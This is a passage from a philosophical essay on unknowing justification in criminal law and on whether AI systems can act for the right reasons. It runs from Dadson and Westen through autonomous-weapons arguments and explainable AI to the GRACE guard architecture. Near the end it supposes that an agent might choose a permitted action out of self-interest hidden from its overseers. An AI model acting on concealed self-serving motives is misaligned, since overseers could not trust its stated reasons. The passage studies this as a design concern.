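| Model Penal Code | Not justified | Justified |

An English case from 1983 is the reverse of Dadson's. Two police officers shot and gravely injured Stephen Waldorf, an unarmed man they had mistaken for a dangerous escaped criminal. They said they fired because they thought he was about to shoot them. The judge told the jury to look at the situation as it had appeared to the officers, and the jury acquitted them. A rule based on belief explains why the officers won and Dadson lost, even though the facts favoured him and not them.

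Some theorists think it matters whether we call an attacker justified or excused, because people may resist an excused attack but not a justified one. J. C. Smith tests this with an innocent man who is shooting grouse when armed police close in. The man realises that they have mistaken him for a gunman and that he will die unless he fires first. Smith thinks he should have a defence whether the police are justified or excused, because it should depend on what we can reasonably expect of him.

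### Murder or attempted murder?

Westen takes Robinson's side, but he thinks that both camps have misunderstood what they disagree about. He starts by setting four conditions for what he calls unwitting justification:

1. One person harms another.
2. The person intends or knows of the harm, or is reckless or negligent about it.
3. The harm is proportionate, and it is necessary to prevent either an imminent harm by the victim or a greater evil.
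4. The person neither knows that the harm is necessary for this nor is conscious that it is likely to be.

The second condition excludes people who have nothing to answer for, such as someone at a shooting range who hits the target and unknowingly kills a terrorist hiding behind it. The fourth excludes ordinary self-defence. Westen uses "justification" here only to name the situation, since he has not yet argued that the person has a defence.

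His main example comes from the philosopher Uwe Steinhoff. Jill has always wanted to murder Earl because she dislikes his nose. She sees him in a restaurant and shoots him dead. Unknown to her, Earl was about to murder an innocent business rival, and shooting him was the only way to prevent it.

If Jill lives where a justification requires knowledge of the facts, the killing was unlawful and she is guilty of murder. If she lives where the facts alone are enough, the killing was lawful and so was not murder, but Westen argues that she is still guilty of attempted murder. Under the Model Penal Code, people commit an attempt if they have the state of mind the full crime requires and do something they believe will bring about the prohibited result. Jill meant to kill Earl and believed she had no justification. She is like someone who stabs a pillow in the dark, thinking it is a sleeping enemy.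 Lawyers call this an impossibility attempt, because facts unknown to the person make the full crime impossible.

Jill also meets the conditions for attempt, as every successful murderer does. Both sides would therefore punish her, and they disagree only about whether her crime is murder or attempted murder. The choice matters because legal systems everywhere punish at least some impossibility attempts less severely than completed crimes. Westen thinks we should decide how to treat Jill by looking at the reason for this leniency.

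Theorists disagree about that reason. Some hold that people deserve more punishment if they cause harm, which fits what courts do but makes desert partly a matter of luck. Others hold that people deserve punishment for a guilty mind and the willingness to act on it, which removes the luck but makes what courts do hard to defend. Westen prefers an answer from Plato's *Laws*. A would-be killer who misses deserves as much punishment as one who succeeds, but the community may give him less than he deserves because it is relieved that his victim is alive. Punishment expresses how a community feels about a crime, and the community should feel differently about a death than about a narrow escape.

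Westen's test is therefore whether society regrets the harm, given what would otherwise have happened. A community that knew everything would have wanted Jill to hit Earl, so she should receive the lighter punishment for an attempt. The same goes for Jack, who maliciously burns Jane's cornfield and unwittingly creates the firebreak that saves the town from a forest fire.

In other cases society is neither relieved nor sorry. Westen imagines a mother who diverts a runaway trolley to kill an enemy trapped on a side track, and then learns that the trolley would otherwise have killed her child. One person would have died either way. Steinhoff believes that a parent who knew the facts could permissibly have diverted the trolley. If so, Westen would convict this mother only of attempted murder.

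In Westen's hardest case, a crew of five is about to bomb a military target, which will save 100 civilians but kill five villagers living nearby as a side effect. The villagers, furious that an earlier bomb killed animals, shoot down the plane without realising that they are saving their own lives. Westen is inclined to think that they could permissibly have done this in self-defence. But 105 people have died so that five could live, and society may well regret that. He therefore allows that the villagers could deserve conviction for the completed crime. So the regret test can support convicting people whose act would have been permissible had they known the facts.

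Dadson's case could go either way on this test. The community may not have been glad to see a wood thief shot in the leg, even though the law allowed an informed constable to fire. If the community regretted the wound, the test supports the conviction. If it was relieved that the thief had not escaped, Dadson was guilty of an attempt at most. The test also concerns how severely to punish people, and Jill could deserve leniency without having a justification.

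### Steinhoff's objections

Steinhoff thinks people are justified in defending themselves only if the facts call for defence and they know it. According to Westen, one of Steinhoff's objections to relying on the facts alone is that it misuses language. If I open my umbrella because it is raining, and it happens to fend off an attacker who has jumped from a window above me, hardly anyone would say I defended myself. Westen replies that "self-defence" can be a technical term in law. That is true, but it gives the law no reason to adopt the technical meaning.

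Steinhoff also argues that Westen's verdict on Jill is incoherent, because the same act cannot be both a justified killing and an unjustified attempt. Anyone who calls the killing justified, Steinhoff says, must acquit Jill entirely. Westen answers that justification applies to harms, while an attempt is a crime of intent. The attempt is complete once someone acts on an intention to cause an unjustified harm, and nothing that happens later can undo it. If a shopkeeper illegally shoots to kill a fleeing shoplifter and misses, the shopkeeper is still guilty of attempted murder even if the police who arrive notice a fire in a nearby apartment building and save many families.

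In Steinhoff's counterexample, a villain will blow up New York unless Kevin tries hard to steal a Matisse, but will also blow it up if Kevin succeeds. Kevin makes a real attempt, hoping that someone will stop him, and someone does. Steinhoff says the attempt was criminal but its results justified it. Westen replies that a real attempt was a reasonable way to save the city, so Kevin never intended anything unjustified and is not guilty of an attempt.

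Westen may be right about Kevin, but the example suggests that an attempt can have justifying grounds of its own. Gardner gives a simpler case in *Justifications and Reasons*. If people will turn against me unless I try to help with an unjust war effort, I have a reason to try but no reason to succeed. Once we allow such grounds, someone who judges by the facts alone needs to explain why the rival's rescue doesn't also count in favour of Jill's attempt. Westen answers that the law punishes attempts for what people intend. This is a sensible view of the offence, but it requires giving up the deeds theory when we move from murder to attempted murder.

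Steinhoff's "gravest" objection is that, judged by all the facts, killing in self-defence is almost never necessary. If Jill had fired at exactly the right moment and angle, her bullet would have hit Earl's in mid-air and saved the rival without killing anyone. Westen replies that this objection would also defeat Steinhoff's own theory, which requires a true belief that the force is necessary. He proposes that a killing is necessary unless the person, given their abilities, was likely to succeed by milder means. Society judges that likelihood from what it knows afterwards, even if the person didn't know it at the time. This answers the objection, since Jill was unlikely to hit a bullet in mid-air, but it makes necessity depend on probabilities and on society's information, so the standard is no longer purely factual.

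Finally, Steinhoff objects that the facts alone give no guidance. If someone asks whether they may shoot at random into a full theatre, an objectivist would apparently have to say that it depends on whom they hit. Westen would tell them not to try to kill anyone whom they believe, or ought to know, they are not justified in killing. Steinhoff would say the same, and would disagree with Westen only over the charge. Westen's reply resembles Graham's defence of objective moral theories, which also need a separate rule for decisions under uncertainty. People would follow a rule about beliefs and evidence, while the facts would determine what crime they had committed.

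### Does logic require the Dadson rule?

J. C. Smith regards the rule as a policy choice, but Christopher (1995), in *Unknowing Justification and the Logical Necessity of the Dadson Principle*, argues that logic requires it in private defence, the English term for defending oneself or others. A case Westen discusses shows how judging by the facts alone can lead to a contradiction. Two armed enemies meet by chance, and at the same instant each decides, out of hatred, to shoot the other. One is slightly quicker and kills the other, who was about to pull the trigger.

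Suppose two enemies shoot at each other, neither knowing of the other's attack. Suppose also that an attack is justified if and only if it stops a wrongful attack, and wrongful if and only if it is not justified. If both attacks are justified, neither enemy faces a wrongful attack, so neither attack is justified. If neither attack is justified, both enemies face a wrongful attack, so both attacks are justified. One attack can't be justified without the other, because the enemies' situations are the same. Requiring an attacker to know the facts that justify the attack avoids the contradiction. Neither enemy knew of the other's attack, so both attacks are wrongful.

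Westen answers that the survivor was permitted to shoot, because the state would contradict itself if it said that she caused a wrongful harm. He would still convict her of attempted murder. The paradox can also be avoided by calling an attack wrongful whenever the attacker intends an unjustified killing. On that definition, both enemies made a wrongful attack, and the survivor also stopped one. This is consistent if one shot can be both a lawful killing and a criminal attempt, which Steinhoff denies. The paradox is therefore an objection to one definition of a wrongful attack, and it doesn't arise in cases such as Jack's fire, where nobody is attacking anyone.

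### Gardner's two-part test

Gardner defends the Dadson rule with an argument about reasons in general. He calls justifying grounds "guiding reasons" and motivating reasons "explanatory reasons". In his view, an act is justified only if there was an undefeated guiding reason for it and the person acted for that reason. This test is stricter than Fletcher's, because someone can know a fact without acting on it. Dadson fails both tests, since he could not have acted on a felony he did not know about.

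Gardner begins by saying that an act needs a justification only if there are reasons against it. A justification outweighs those reasons but does not cancel them. Even if Dadson had known about the convictions, the thief's injury would still have been a reason not to fire. The law may permit an act that is still regrettable, so Gardner rejects Robinson's description of justified behaviour as "correct behaviour" that the law encourages.

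Gardner then argues that reasons for and against an action are there to guide the action, and that other things being equal it is enough if we do as they require. He calls this the grain of truth in Robinson's theory. He rejects the view, which he associates with Kant, that reasons exist to be our motives, so that a person who does the right thing for some other reason has not followed them.

But a reason can only guide people by motivating them. Gardner therefore adds a principle of rationality, that one should always act for some undefeated reason. In a short restatement of *Justifications and Reasons*, he gives the example of choosing between mowing the lawn and finishing a paper. Suppose the day is fine, the grass is long, he needs the exercise and someone has asked him to mow, and together these reasons outweigh the case for writing. All four are then undefeated, and he is justified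 if he mows for any one of them, even if he hasn't thought about the others or weighed anything up. But if he mows at daybreak only to annoy his neighbours, who do not deserve it, he is not justified, even though the good reasons for mowing all still apply.

Gardner defends the principle on instrumental grounds. He holds that a principle of rationality is sound if people who follow it in their reasoning are more likely to do what their reasons require. People who look for an undefeated reason and act on it will tend to do the right thing, and one such reason is enough, because it guarantees that the reasons against the act do not defeat the case for it. He thinks this holds even in a legal system whose only aim is to prevent harm. If acts of self-defence generally prevent harm, people who act to defend themselves will prevent it more reliably than people who act out of spite in the same situations.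 This is a direct reply to Robinson, whose argument starts from harm.

Gardner concludes that it is pointless to cite a good reason if one did not act on it. Jill might cite Earl's plan to kill his rival to justify shooting Earl. Gardner would ask her to name an undefeated reason for which she did shoot. If she could, that reason would justify her by itself, and Earl's plan would add nothing. She cannot, because her reason for shooting Earl was his nose.

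As a result, reasons for and against an act count under different conditions. A reason in favour counts only if the person acted for it, while a reason against counts whether or not it played any part in their thinking, because nobody can act for a reason against what they are doing. So bad side effects can count against an act, but good effects count in its favour only if the person intended them. If Jill's bullet had also wounded a waiter, the wound would count against her even though she didn't intend it. The rival's survival would not count in her favour, because she didn't intend that either.

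In criminal law, a prohibition rules out almost every reason for doing what it forbids, and a defence such as self-defence makes an exception for particular reasons. Only people who act for one of those reasons can use the defence. Gardner accepts that a legal system could write the same considerations into the definition of the offence instead. Motive would then be irrelevant, as it was in *Deller*. He also denies that justifications instruct the public. They permit people to act for certain reasons but give them no new reason to act, which weakens Robinson's claim that the law communicates better if it leaves motives out.

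### Does this show that a lucky act is unjustified?

The instrumental defence supports the principle as a policy for reasoning, but it much less clearly supports a verdict on a single act. Suppose a ship's navigator ignores the charts, guesses a course and happens to miss every rock. We can criticise the navigator and refuse to sail with them again, but the course was safe. Jill's case seems similar. Gardner himself says that reasons are there to guide actions, and the balance of reasons favoured her action. Her way of deciding whom to shoot would usually lead to a wrongful death, which is a good reason to fear her but does not show that this death was wrongful.

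Gardner argues that unused reasons add nothing. That would make Jill's appeal to Earl's plan pointless only if a person must act for an undefeated reason to be justified, and Robinson denies this requirement.

A comparison with belief helps Gardner more. If a gullible man believes a rumour that happens to be true, his belief is true but not justified, because of how he came to hold it. Gardner thinks justification works in broadly the same way for actions. We could then say that Jill did the right thing but had no justification for doing it. That position is coherent and fits how most of us would talk about her. But it doesn't tell a court what to do with someone like her, since it is compatible with both a conviction for murder and the conviction for attempted murder that Westen proposes.

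In *Reply to Critics*, Gardner (2007) acknowledges that readers may find little positive argument in the earlier paper, which he says mainly sets out a view and shows that it is coherent and fits ordinary moral experience. He also defends his view that someone who makes a reasonable mistake has a justified belief but performs an unjustified action, and so is excused. Victor Tadros objected that nobody could then be justified in taking a sensible risk that turned out badly, since some further fact would always have counted against taking it. Gardner is not sure that this follows, because a risk may itself be a fact that gives us a reason to act. But he would not much mind if unlucky gambles could only be excused.

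Hamish Stewart objected that a man who reasonably but mistakenly believes he is being attacked has as much right to respect himself as one who faces a real attack. Gardner agrees, since someone with a full excuse has nothing to reproach himself for. But Gardner thinks such a person would still wish he had been justified, because he wants his actions to fit the reasons that really existed.

### Three frozen payments

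These legal tests apply to the payment agent only by analogy, because it is not a defendant and freezing an invoice is not a crime. Suppose the company owes its suppliers prompt payment and counts every freeze as a breach of that duty unless it is justified. The table gives the verdicts on three cases. In the misread rule, the agent knew nothing of the hijack. In the idle warning, it had read the bank's report but took the invoice for a duplicate. In the false alarm, it acted on a credible report of a hijack that never happened.

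| Test | Misread rule | Idle warning | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson: the facts | Justified | Justified | Excused |
| Fletcher: the facts and knowledge of them | Not justified | Justified | Excused |
| Model Penal Code: belief | Not justified | Justified, if the agent believed the report | Justified |
| Gardner: the facts and acting on them | Not justified | Not justified | Excused |

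The idle warning is the only version on which Fletcher and Gardner disagree. A human clerk might know that intruders control the account but freeze the payment only because she thinks it is a duplicate. Her knowledge satisfies Fletcher's test, even though it didn't affect what she did. Gardner requires her to have acted on that knowledge, and he cites *R v Thain*, a Northern Irish case from 1985, as a case where the distinction between beliefs and reasons became pivotal. Fletcher's test is easier to apply to a software agent, because its records can show that it read the report. The test is also easier to pass by luck, since an agent that reads every report will often have the right information when it freezes a payment for a bad reason.

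Westen's verdict on Jill does not apply to the misread rule, because Jill believed she had no justification, whereas the agent believed it was following company rules. Even a human clerk who made the same mistake would have no guilty mind, and so would not be guilty of an attempt. But Gardner would not excuse the freeze, because the text of the rule did not support the agent's reading. Westen's use of Plato still helps to show that the company can be relieved that its £8,000 is safe and also take the misreading as seriously as if the agent had held up a genuine payment. In the idle warning, whether Gardner would excuse the agent depends on how closely the invoice resembled one already paid.

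In the false alarm, the freeze is justified only under the Model Penal Code's test. The supplier, whose money was late for no good reason, may care about the difference. J. C. Smith explains that someone who uses force because of an honest mistake can be innocent in a criminal court and still have to pay damages in a civil court, which decides who should bear a loss that has already happened. Similarly, the company could find no fault with its agent and still compensate the supplier for the delay.

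## Can an AI system act for the right reasons, and does it matter if it cannot?

An agent that freezes a hijacked payment saves its company £8,000, whatever led it to do so. That saving doesn't settle whether the freeze has moral worth, meaning that the agent deserves credit for it. Philosophers disagree about which reasons earn such credit, whether machines can act for reasons at all, and whether it matters if they can't.

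### The honest shopkeeper and Huckleberry Finn

Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) contains the classic example of a right act that earns no credit. A shopkeeper charges everyone the same price, even a child, because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Kant held that the act conforms to duty but has no moral worth, because the shopkeeper does not act from duty. The child is treated fairly, but the shopkeeper would lose his motive for charging fairly if he found a way to cheat without anyone noticing. A payment agent that froze suspicious payments only because its overseers rate such freezes highly would be in the same position.

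For Kant, acting from duty means doing something because it is one's duty. In 2010, Julia Markovits defended a less demanding condition, on which an act has moral worth if the person's reasons for doing it are the reasons that make it right. If someone pulls a stranger out of a river because the stranger would otherwise drown, she earns credit even if she never thinks about duty, because that danger is what makes the rescue right. The reward-seeker in Markovits's burning house earns none, because the child's danger matters to him only as a way of making money. The shopkeeper also earns none, because he ought to charge fairly to avoid exploiting his young customer's inexperience, and this plays no part in his decision.

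Nomy Arpaly goes further and argues that people can earn credit for acts they believe to be wrong. Her example is Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, a white boy who travels down the Mississippi with Jim, a man escaping from slavery. Huck believes, as adults have taught him, that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner, so he decides to turn Jim in. But when two men hunting for runaways ask about the man on his raft, Huck can't bring himself to do it and tells them Jim is white. Afterwards he blames himself for being weak.

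Arpaly thinks we should look at why Huck's resolve failed. On the raft, Huck has talked with Jim, heard about his hopes and fears, and come to see him as a person much like himself. Seeing Jim this way stops Huck from betraying him, and the betrayal would be wrong because Jim is such a person. So Huck responds to a moral reason without recognising it as one. If he had kept quiet out of squeamishness or on a whim, he would deserve no credit.

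Paulina Sliwa replied in 2016 that moral worth requires moral knowledge. In her view, the person must want to do what is right, know that the act is right, and act because of both. An older example from Barbara Herman shows the appeal of this view. Late at night, a sympathetic person sees someone struggling with a heavy load at the back door of an art museum and wants to help. Acting on sympathy does good in other cases, but here the person would be assisting a theft. If people help others without any grasp of when helping is right, their doing right seems partly a matter of luck. Huck fails Sliwa's condition because he is sure that he is doing wrong, although we can still admire his feelings for Jim.

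Arpaly and Markovits can answer that the museum case is not a counterexample to their views, because helping a thief is not right, so nothing makes it right. When Huck protects Jim, by contrast, what moves him is what makes the act right. The dispute is then whether that match is enough or whether the person must also recognize it.

### Credit for the unfamiliar address

In the fifth version of the frozen payment, the agent freezes any payment with an unfamiliar e-mail address attached. Even if the agent can have motives, it earns no credit on any of these views. The freeze is right because the money would otherwise go to thieves, but the agent reacts to the address, which is only a proxy for that danger.

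This agent differs from Huckleberry Finn, who responds to Jim's humanity and lacks only the belief that it is a moral reason. The agent would keep the payment frozen even after the supplier had confirmed the address, so it isn't responding to the hijack, with or without a name for it. A closer counterpart to Huck would be an agent that had no concept of a hijack but weighed many signs of one, looked for more when they conflicted, and released the money once the danger had passed. That agent could deserve credit on Arpaly's view, but on Sliwa's it would deserve credit only if it also knew that freezing the payment was right and cared about doing right.

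The false alarm shows that whether an act has moral worth also depends on whether objectivism or perspectivism is true. Objectivists deny that the freeze was right, and an act that isn't right cannot have moral worth on any of these views. Perspectivists think the freeze was right, so they can credit an agent that acted on the bank's report.

### The argument about autonomous weapons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that machines cannot act for the right reasons, and that this counts against letting them kill. Their subject was autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input. Other critics worry that such weapons will confuse civilians with soldiers, but better engineering might remove that worry. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser wanted an objection that would outlast any improvement in the technology. As Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous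 weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, describes it, their objection applies even to weapons that make moral decisions as well as humans do. Their argument has four steps:

1. Anyone who decides in war whether a person lives or dies must decide for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires certain attitudes. On one account these are a belief and a desire. On another, the agent must take some consideration to count in favour of the act, which is an attitude much like a belief.
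3. Autonomous weapons have no such attitudes.
4. Autonomous weapons therefore cannot act for the right reasons, so there is a moral objection to letting them decide whom to kill.

Dombrovszki (2021) explains in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* that just war theory usually requires right intentions of the leaders who take a country to war, and that Purves, Jenkins and Strawser begin their argument by also requiring them of each soldier in each act. They support this requirement with an example of two imaginary soldiers.

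In one example, a racist longs to murder members of a certain ethnic group. A neighbouring country whose soldiers mostly belong to that group invades, and he enlists so that he can kill them. He attacks only legitimate targets and uses no more force than the rules allow, but he always kills out of hatred. Most people would find something wrong with his killings, or with an army that knowingly sent him to the front.

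The other is a sociopath who enlists because he likes following orders. He takes no pleasure in causing harm, but he doesn't see harm as a reason against an act. He too follows all the rules, and he fights well because other people's suffering leaves him unmoved. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser conclude that anyone uneasy about deploying him should be equally uneasy about deploying autonomous weapons, which also kill without appreciating any moral reason.

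They do not think this objection rules out such weapons altogether. It always applies, but other considerations can outweigh it, for instance if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than human soldiers. They accept the odd-looking consequence that the objection applies to an intelligent landmine that selects its victims but not to an ordinary one. The intelligent mine could still be the better weapon overall because it would spare civilians.

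### Does a weapon need beliefs?

The second and third steps depend on what beliefs and desires are. Purves and Jenkins returned to the argument with Michael Skerker in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, where they say that these attitudes probably require phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be the system. They contrast their view with that of Robert Sparrow, who imagines future robots whose agency works much like ours in almost every functional respect.

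In 2015, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser had in mind narrow weapons systems that couldn't hold a conversation. Current language models can list the considerations for and against an action and revise a plan when someone points out a mistake. These abilities matter if belief depends on what a state does. They don't refute the view that belief requires consciousness, since a system could have them without being conscious. Yetman's conditions for representation concern information and its role in behaviour, and don't include consciousness. On a view of that kind, the third step is an empirical claim about each system, and better technology could make it false.

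The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* makes an engineering argument that military robots will certainly make mistakes, so a useful one must be able to interpret people's expressions of blame and respond appropriately. Whether or not it felt remorse, a robot that changed its behaviour in response to blame would differ from an incorrigible sociopath in a way that matters to everyone near it.

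### Does killing for no reason make the act worse?

Even if weapons cannot act for reasons, the first step may be false. *Deploying Racist Soldiers* (2018) argues that Purves, Jenkins and Strawser mistake what makes an agent morally good for what makes an act morally good. Scanlon's example of a patient who should get a drug even though the doctor relishes his death supports this distinction. Similarly, we can despise the racist soldier and still think each of his shots was permissible.

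The sociopath is the more important case, because an autonomous weapon doesn't hate anyone. Our unease about him may have little to do with his reasons when he kills lawfully. A real person with no concern for others would be dangerous as soon as his orders were unclear or he saw an advantage in ignoring them. In the example, he always follows the rules, but it is hard to stop worrying about what he might do next. That worry is a good reason not to deploy an unreliable weapon, but it doesn't support an objection that is supposed to apply to reliable ones.

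Skerker and his co-authors also acknowledge that the argument "cuts both ways", because a weapon that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers kill from evil motives, a concern about wrong reasons would favour replacing them with machines. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) defends a stronger claim, that such weapons are morally preferable even to soldiers who are likely, but not certain, to act for the right reasons. It allows that a concern with reasons would favour ideal soldiers, but no army is made up of them, and the case for sparing lives could outweigh even that preference.

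How machines compare with human soldiers depends on how bad it is to act for no reason. Suppose 90 out of 100 soldiers act for good reasons and ten act out of hatred. If killing for no reason is neutral, replacing all 100 with machines loses the value of the 90 good motives and removes the harm of the ten bad ones. If it is almost as bad as killing out of hatred, the machines are much worse than the soldiers. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser need something close to the second view, and their main evidence for it is the example of the sociopath.

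Dombrovszki points out that driverless cars may also have to make decisions that cost lives. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser reply that cars have a peaceful purpose and would rarely face such decisions, whereas weapons would face them all the time. Dombrovszki answers that soldiers are legitimate targets, so only accidental killings of civilians should count in the comparison. This answer overlooks the case of the racist soldier, who kills only legitimate targets and still seems to do something wrong.

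Dombrovszki has a better reply, which appeals to the military chain of command. Armies want weapons that follow orders exactly and have no moral sense, and it may be enough if the commander who gives the orders has the right intention. This is plausible for a weapon sent against a particular target, but less so for one that chooses its own targets, because a commander can have an excellent reason to deploy it and no view about the person it kills. The payment agent raises the same difficulty. The company deployed it to stop fraud, but in the misread-rule case this good purpose doesn't explain why the agent froze the hijacked payment.

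Skerker and colleagues raise a different objection that doesn't depend on anyone's motive. They think soldiers on both sides give up their right not to be attacked, but only to agents who can reason morally and understand the value of human life. In their view, artificial agents can't understand that value because they have no personal projects and no sense of their own mortality. Enemy soldiers have therefore given permission to kill them only to other people, and a commander can't pass that permission on to a machine. On this account, even the racist soldier has a stronger claim to that permission than the weapon does, because he can understand the value of the lives he takes, although he ignores it. The argument rests on a contested view of what soldiers have agreed to. Skerker and colleagues offer it less to convince sceptics than to explain why so many people find killing by machines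 grotesque.

None of these arguments gives a supplier much reason to object when software holds up an invoice. The requirement to act for the right reasons is most plausible when a life is at stake, but here a wrongly frozen payment costs £200. The company still has a practical interest in the agent's reasons, because they help it predict how the agent will handle the next invoice.

### Can we explain a machine's output by its reasons?

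In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue that it can be fitting to explain an AI system's behaviour by appeal to its practical reasons and reasoning. They start from the claim that we rely on these systems because they are useful. Some of them have argued elsewhere that a system that works well gives outputs the facts favour across a wide range of situations, so its success is not mere luck. They conclude that it must be responding to those facts in some way.

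They use a functional notion of a motivating reason. A piece of information is a system's reason for an output if it plays the right part in producing that output, even if the system isn't aware of it. They also want to help people deciding whether to follow a system's advice. Suppose the payment agent recommends a freeze and a clerk disagrees. They may disagree about the facts, perhaps because the agent has a bank report that the clerk hasn't seen. Or they may agree that the address is new but disagree about how much this matters once the supplier has confirmed it. A clerk who knows what the agent relied on, and how much weight it gave each item, can tell which kind of disagreement it is and settle it sensibly.

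Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, denies that current methods of explaining AI outputs, known as explainable AI, reveal a system's reasons. Many of these methods show which parts of an input most affected an output. Graff considers two families of theories about what it means to explain an action by the agent's reasons.

According to one family of theories, such an explanation identifies states that cause the action or dispose the agent to perform it. But a motivating reason involves a normative attitude, in which the agent treats something as counting in favour of the action. Graff finds it unclear how the causal states of an opaque model could amount to that. In the false alarm, for example, an analysis might show that certain words in the bank's report raised the probability of a freeze. This would not show that the agent treated those words as favouring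 the freeze. The same kind of finding could describe the nervous climber in Davidson's example, whose thoughts made him let go of the rope.

Theories in the other family say that a reason explanation must show the decision in a favourable light from the decision-maker's point of view. Whoever gives the explanation should be able to answer further questions accurately, such as why an unfamiliar address should count in favour of a freeze. A human clerk could answer that thieves often write from new addresses and that she wants to protect the company's money. Graff argues that opaque models, and the methods for explaining them, cannot supply accurate answers like these. Such answers also presuppose that the decision-maker has recognisable beliefs and concerns. Graff recommends calling the explanations causal, because talk of reasons could create false expectations and lead users to rely too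 heavily on the systems.

Defenders of reason explanations sometimes reply that we accept a short statement of a person's reasons without knowing what happened in their brain, so perhaps we should accept the same from a machine. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* rejects the comparison because people who give a reason for a decision often hold themselves to it afterwards, which helps to make the reason true of them. A clerk who says that she froze a payment because of a bank report has some motive to take the next report seriously. A separate program that explains a model's output has no such effect on the model.

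A language-model agent complicates Graff's argument because it can answer questions about its own decision and read those answers before making the next decision. But Graff's condition requires the answers to be accurate, not just fluent. The disagreement with Schmidt and her co-authors is also partly about what a reason is. If a motivating reason is just information that plays a certain role in producing an output, then a method that correctly identified that information and its role would have found the reason. It would not have done so if a motivating reason also requires the agent to have concerns of its own. Either way, a clerk deciding whether to overrule the agent would want to know whether it relied on the address or on the bank's report.

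### Reasons for a smoke detector

A system might have good reasons to do something even if it can't act for them. Watkins (2025), in *Reasons for Non-Agents*, rejects philosophers' usual assumption that there can be normative reasons only for agents, arguing that there are reasons for a smoke detector to sound its alarm when exposed to smoke, and for a Venus flytrap to close around its prey. If Watkins is right, theories that explain normative reasons in terms of good practical reasoning face a problem, since a smoke detector does no reasoning.

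On Watkins's view, the hijack can justify the payment agent's freeze whether or not the agent has a mind. Someone who rejects this view can still say that the hijack gives the company a reason to want the freeze. Neither claim gives the agent a motivating reason. A smoke detector's alarm can also be justified, but we wouldn't credit the detector with moral worth.

We can still ask whether a simple device responded to the right thing. Suppose steam from a shower sets off a smoke detector while an unnoticed fire burns in the kitchen. The fire is a good reason for the alarm to sound, but it didn't cause the alarm. The family is lucky, and should check whether the detector also responds to smoke. This case is much like the misread rule, and we can describe it without saying that the detector believes or wants anything. For many practical purposes, a company can examine its payment agent the same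 way while philosophers disagree about whether the agent has reasons of its own.

### Building the reasons in

Some designers try to avoid the problem of hidden reasons by writing the reasons down before the system acts. In 2024 Kevin Baum and colleagues proposed a "reason-based shield" for reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards. A shield blocks an agent's forbidden actions. Theirs uses a list of normative reasons to determine which actions are forbidden, and a human judge can correct the list case by case.

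Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, develop this idea into a design for AI agents of almost any kind. They object that most current systems "flatten" two tasks into one by using a single opaque function both to pursue a goal and to respect moral limits. This makes it hard to find out why the system made a choice, to challenge it, or to test the moral part separately. GRACE, short for Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt, divides the work among three modules:

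- The *Moral Module* works out from explicit reasons which types of action are permissible, such as "protect this information" or "report this risk".
- The *Decision-Making Module* contains the original AI agent, which proposes a specific action that suits its goal and belongs to a permitted type.
- The *Guard* checks the proposal and blocks it if it does not belong to a permitted type.

A *Moral Advisor* outside the system, such as a user or a committee of experts, reviews the system's actions. When the advisor finds a violation, they give feedback identifying the action taken, the type of action required, and why it was required.

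The Moral Module uses a logic that the philosopher John Horty developed for reasons that can defeat one another. It stores a set of possible reasons, a set of default rules and an order of priority among the rules. A default rule has the form P(X) → φ(X), which means that P being true of X is a reason to perform an action of type φ. Unlike a strict rule, a default can lose to a conflicting default with higher priority. A default that loses stays in the system and applies again in the next case.

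Jahn and his co-authors illustrate the design with an AI therapy assistant that starts with two defaults, one for protecting private information and a higher-priority one for following the patient's expressed wishes. A patient then writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The patient's location is private information, so the Moral Module requires the assistant to protect it, and the assistant does nothing. The advisor objects that the harm was foreseeable and that the assistant should have reported the risk. The module then adds reporting the risk as a third default, with priority over privacy.

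| If | There is a reason to | Takes priority over |
|---|---|---|
| Information is private | Protect it | Neither of the others |
| The patient expresses a wish | Follow it | Privacy |
| Harm is foreseeable | Report the risk | Privacy |

Suppose the patient sends the same message but also asks the assistant not to intervene. The second and third defaults now conflict, and the order of priority does not settle which takes precedence. The Moral Module therefore permits either reporting the risk or respecting the wish, and the Decision-Making Module has to choose. It may estimate how likely the patient is to come to harm, whether an intervention would work, and how each option would affect its own goal. If it decides to report the risk and proposes calling a number, the Guard checks the number and can reject the call if the number does not reach an emergency service.

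### Does GRACE act for the reasons it lists?

When the Moral Module permits only one type of action, the listed reason helps to explain what the system does, because the Guard would block anything else. But when the patient asks the assistant not to intervene, the module permits two incompatible responses, and the original AI agent chooses between them. The agent could report the risk because the patient is in danger or because keeping the patient in therapy serves its goal, and the Guard would approve the report either way. If it acted for the second reason, it would resemble Kant's shopkeeper, who charges fair prices out of self-interest. So although GRACE makes the reasons for its limits explicit, the agent's reasons for choosing within those limits can remain hidden.

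People who deny that machines have moral reasons can still support designs of this kind. *Decision-makers without Reasons*, Graff's 2026 doctoral dissertation, argues that AI systems have no moral reasons because they don't share our "form of life", an idea from Ludwig Wittgenstein. It also argues that we cannot trust them to respond well across a wide range of cases, because they lack the uncodified skill of seeing what is morally relevant in a situation. But it allows that "functionally moral" systems, which respond to morally important features without having moral reasons, may be feasible in limited domains.

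Graff's own formal model also builds on Horty's logic, but it gives numerical values to facts and rules so that reasons can add up. Suppose an invoice is due, which favours paying it, but it has a new sender address, an odd amount and a strange time of arrival. If the rule for paying due invoices has priority over the rule for each warning sign, then under a simple ranking the agent should pay. With numbers, the due date might have a weight of 5 and each warning sign a weight of 2. The three signs then add up to 6, so the agent should freeze the payment.

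### Why following recognised reasons is not enough

Baum and colleagues described their 2024 design as restricting an agent to actions that are "(internally) morally justified", meaning that they conform to the normative reasons the system recognises. An action can meet this standard even when the facts, or even the evidence in front of the agent, count decisively against it. The standard also falls short of Gardner's two-part test, which requires that there be a genuine undefeated reason for the action and that the agent act for that reason.

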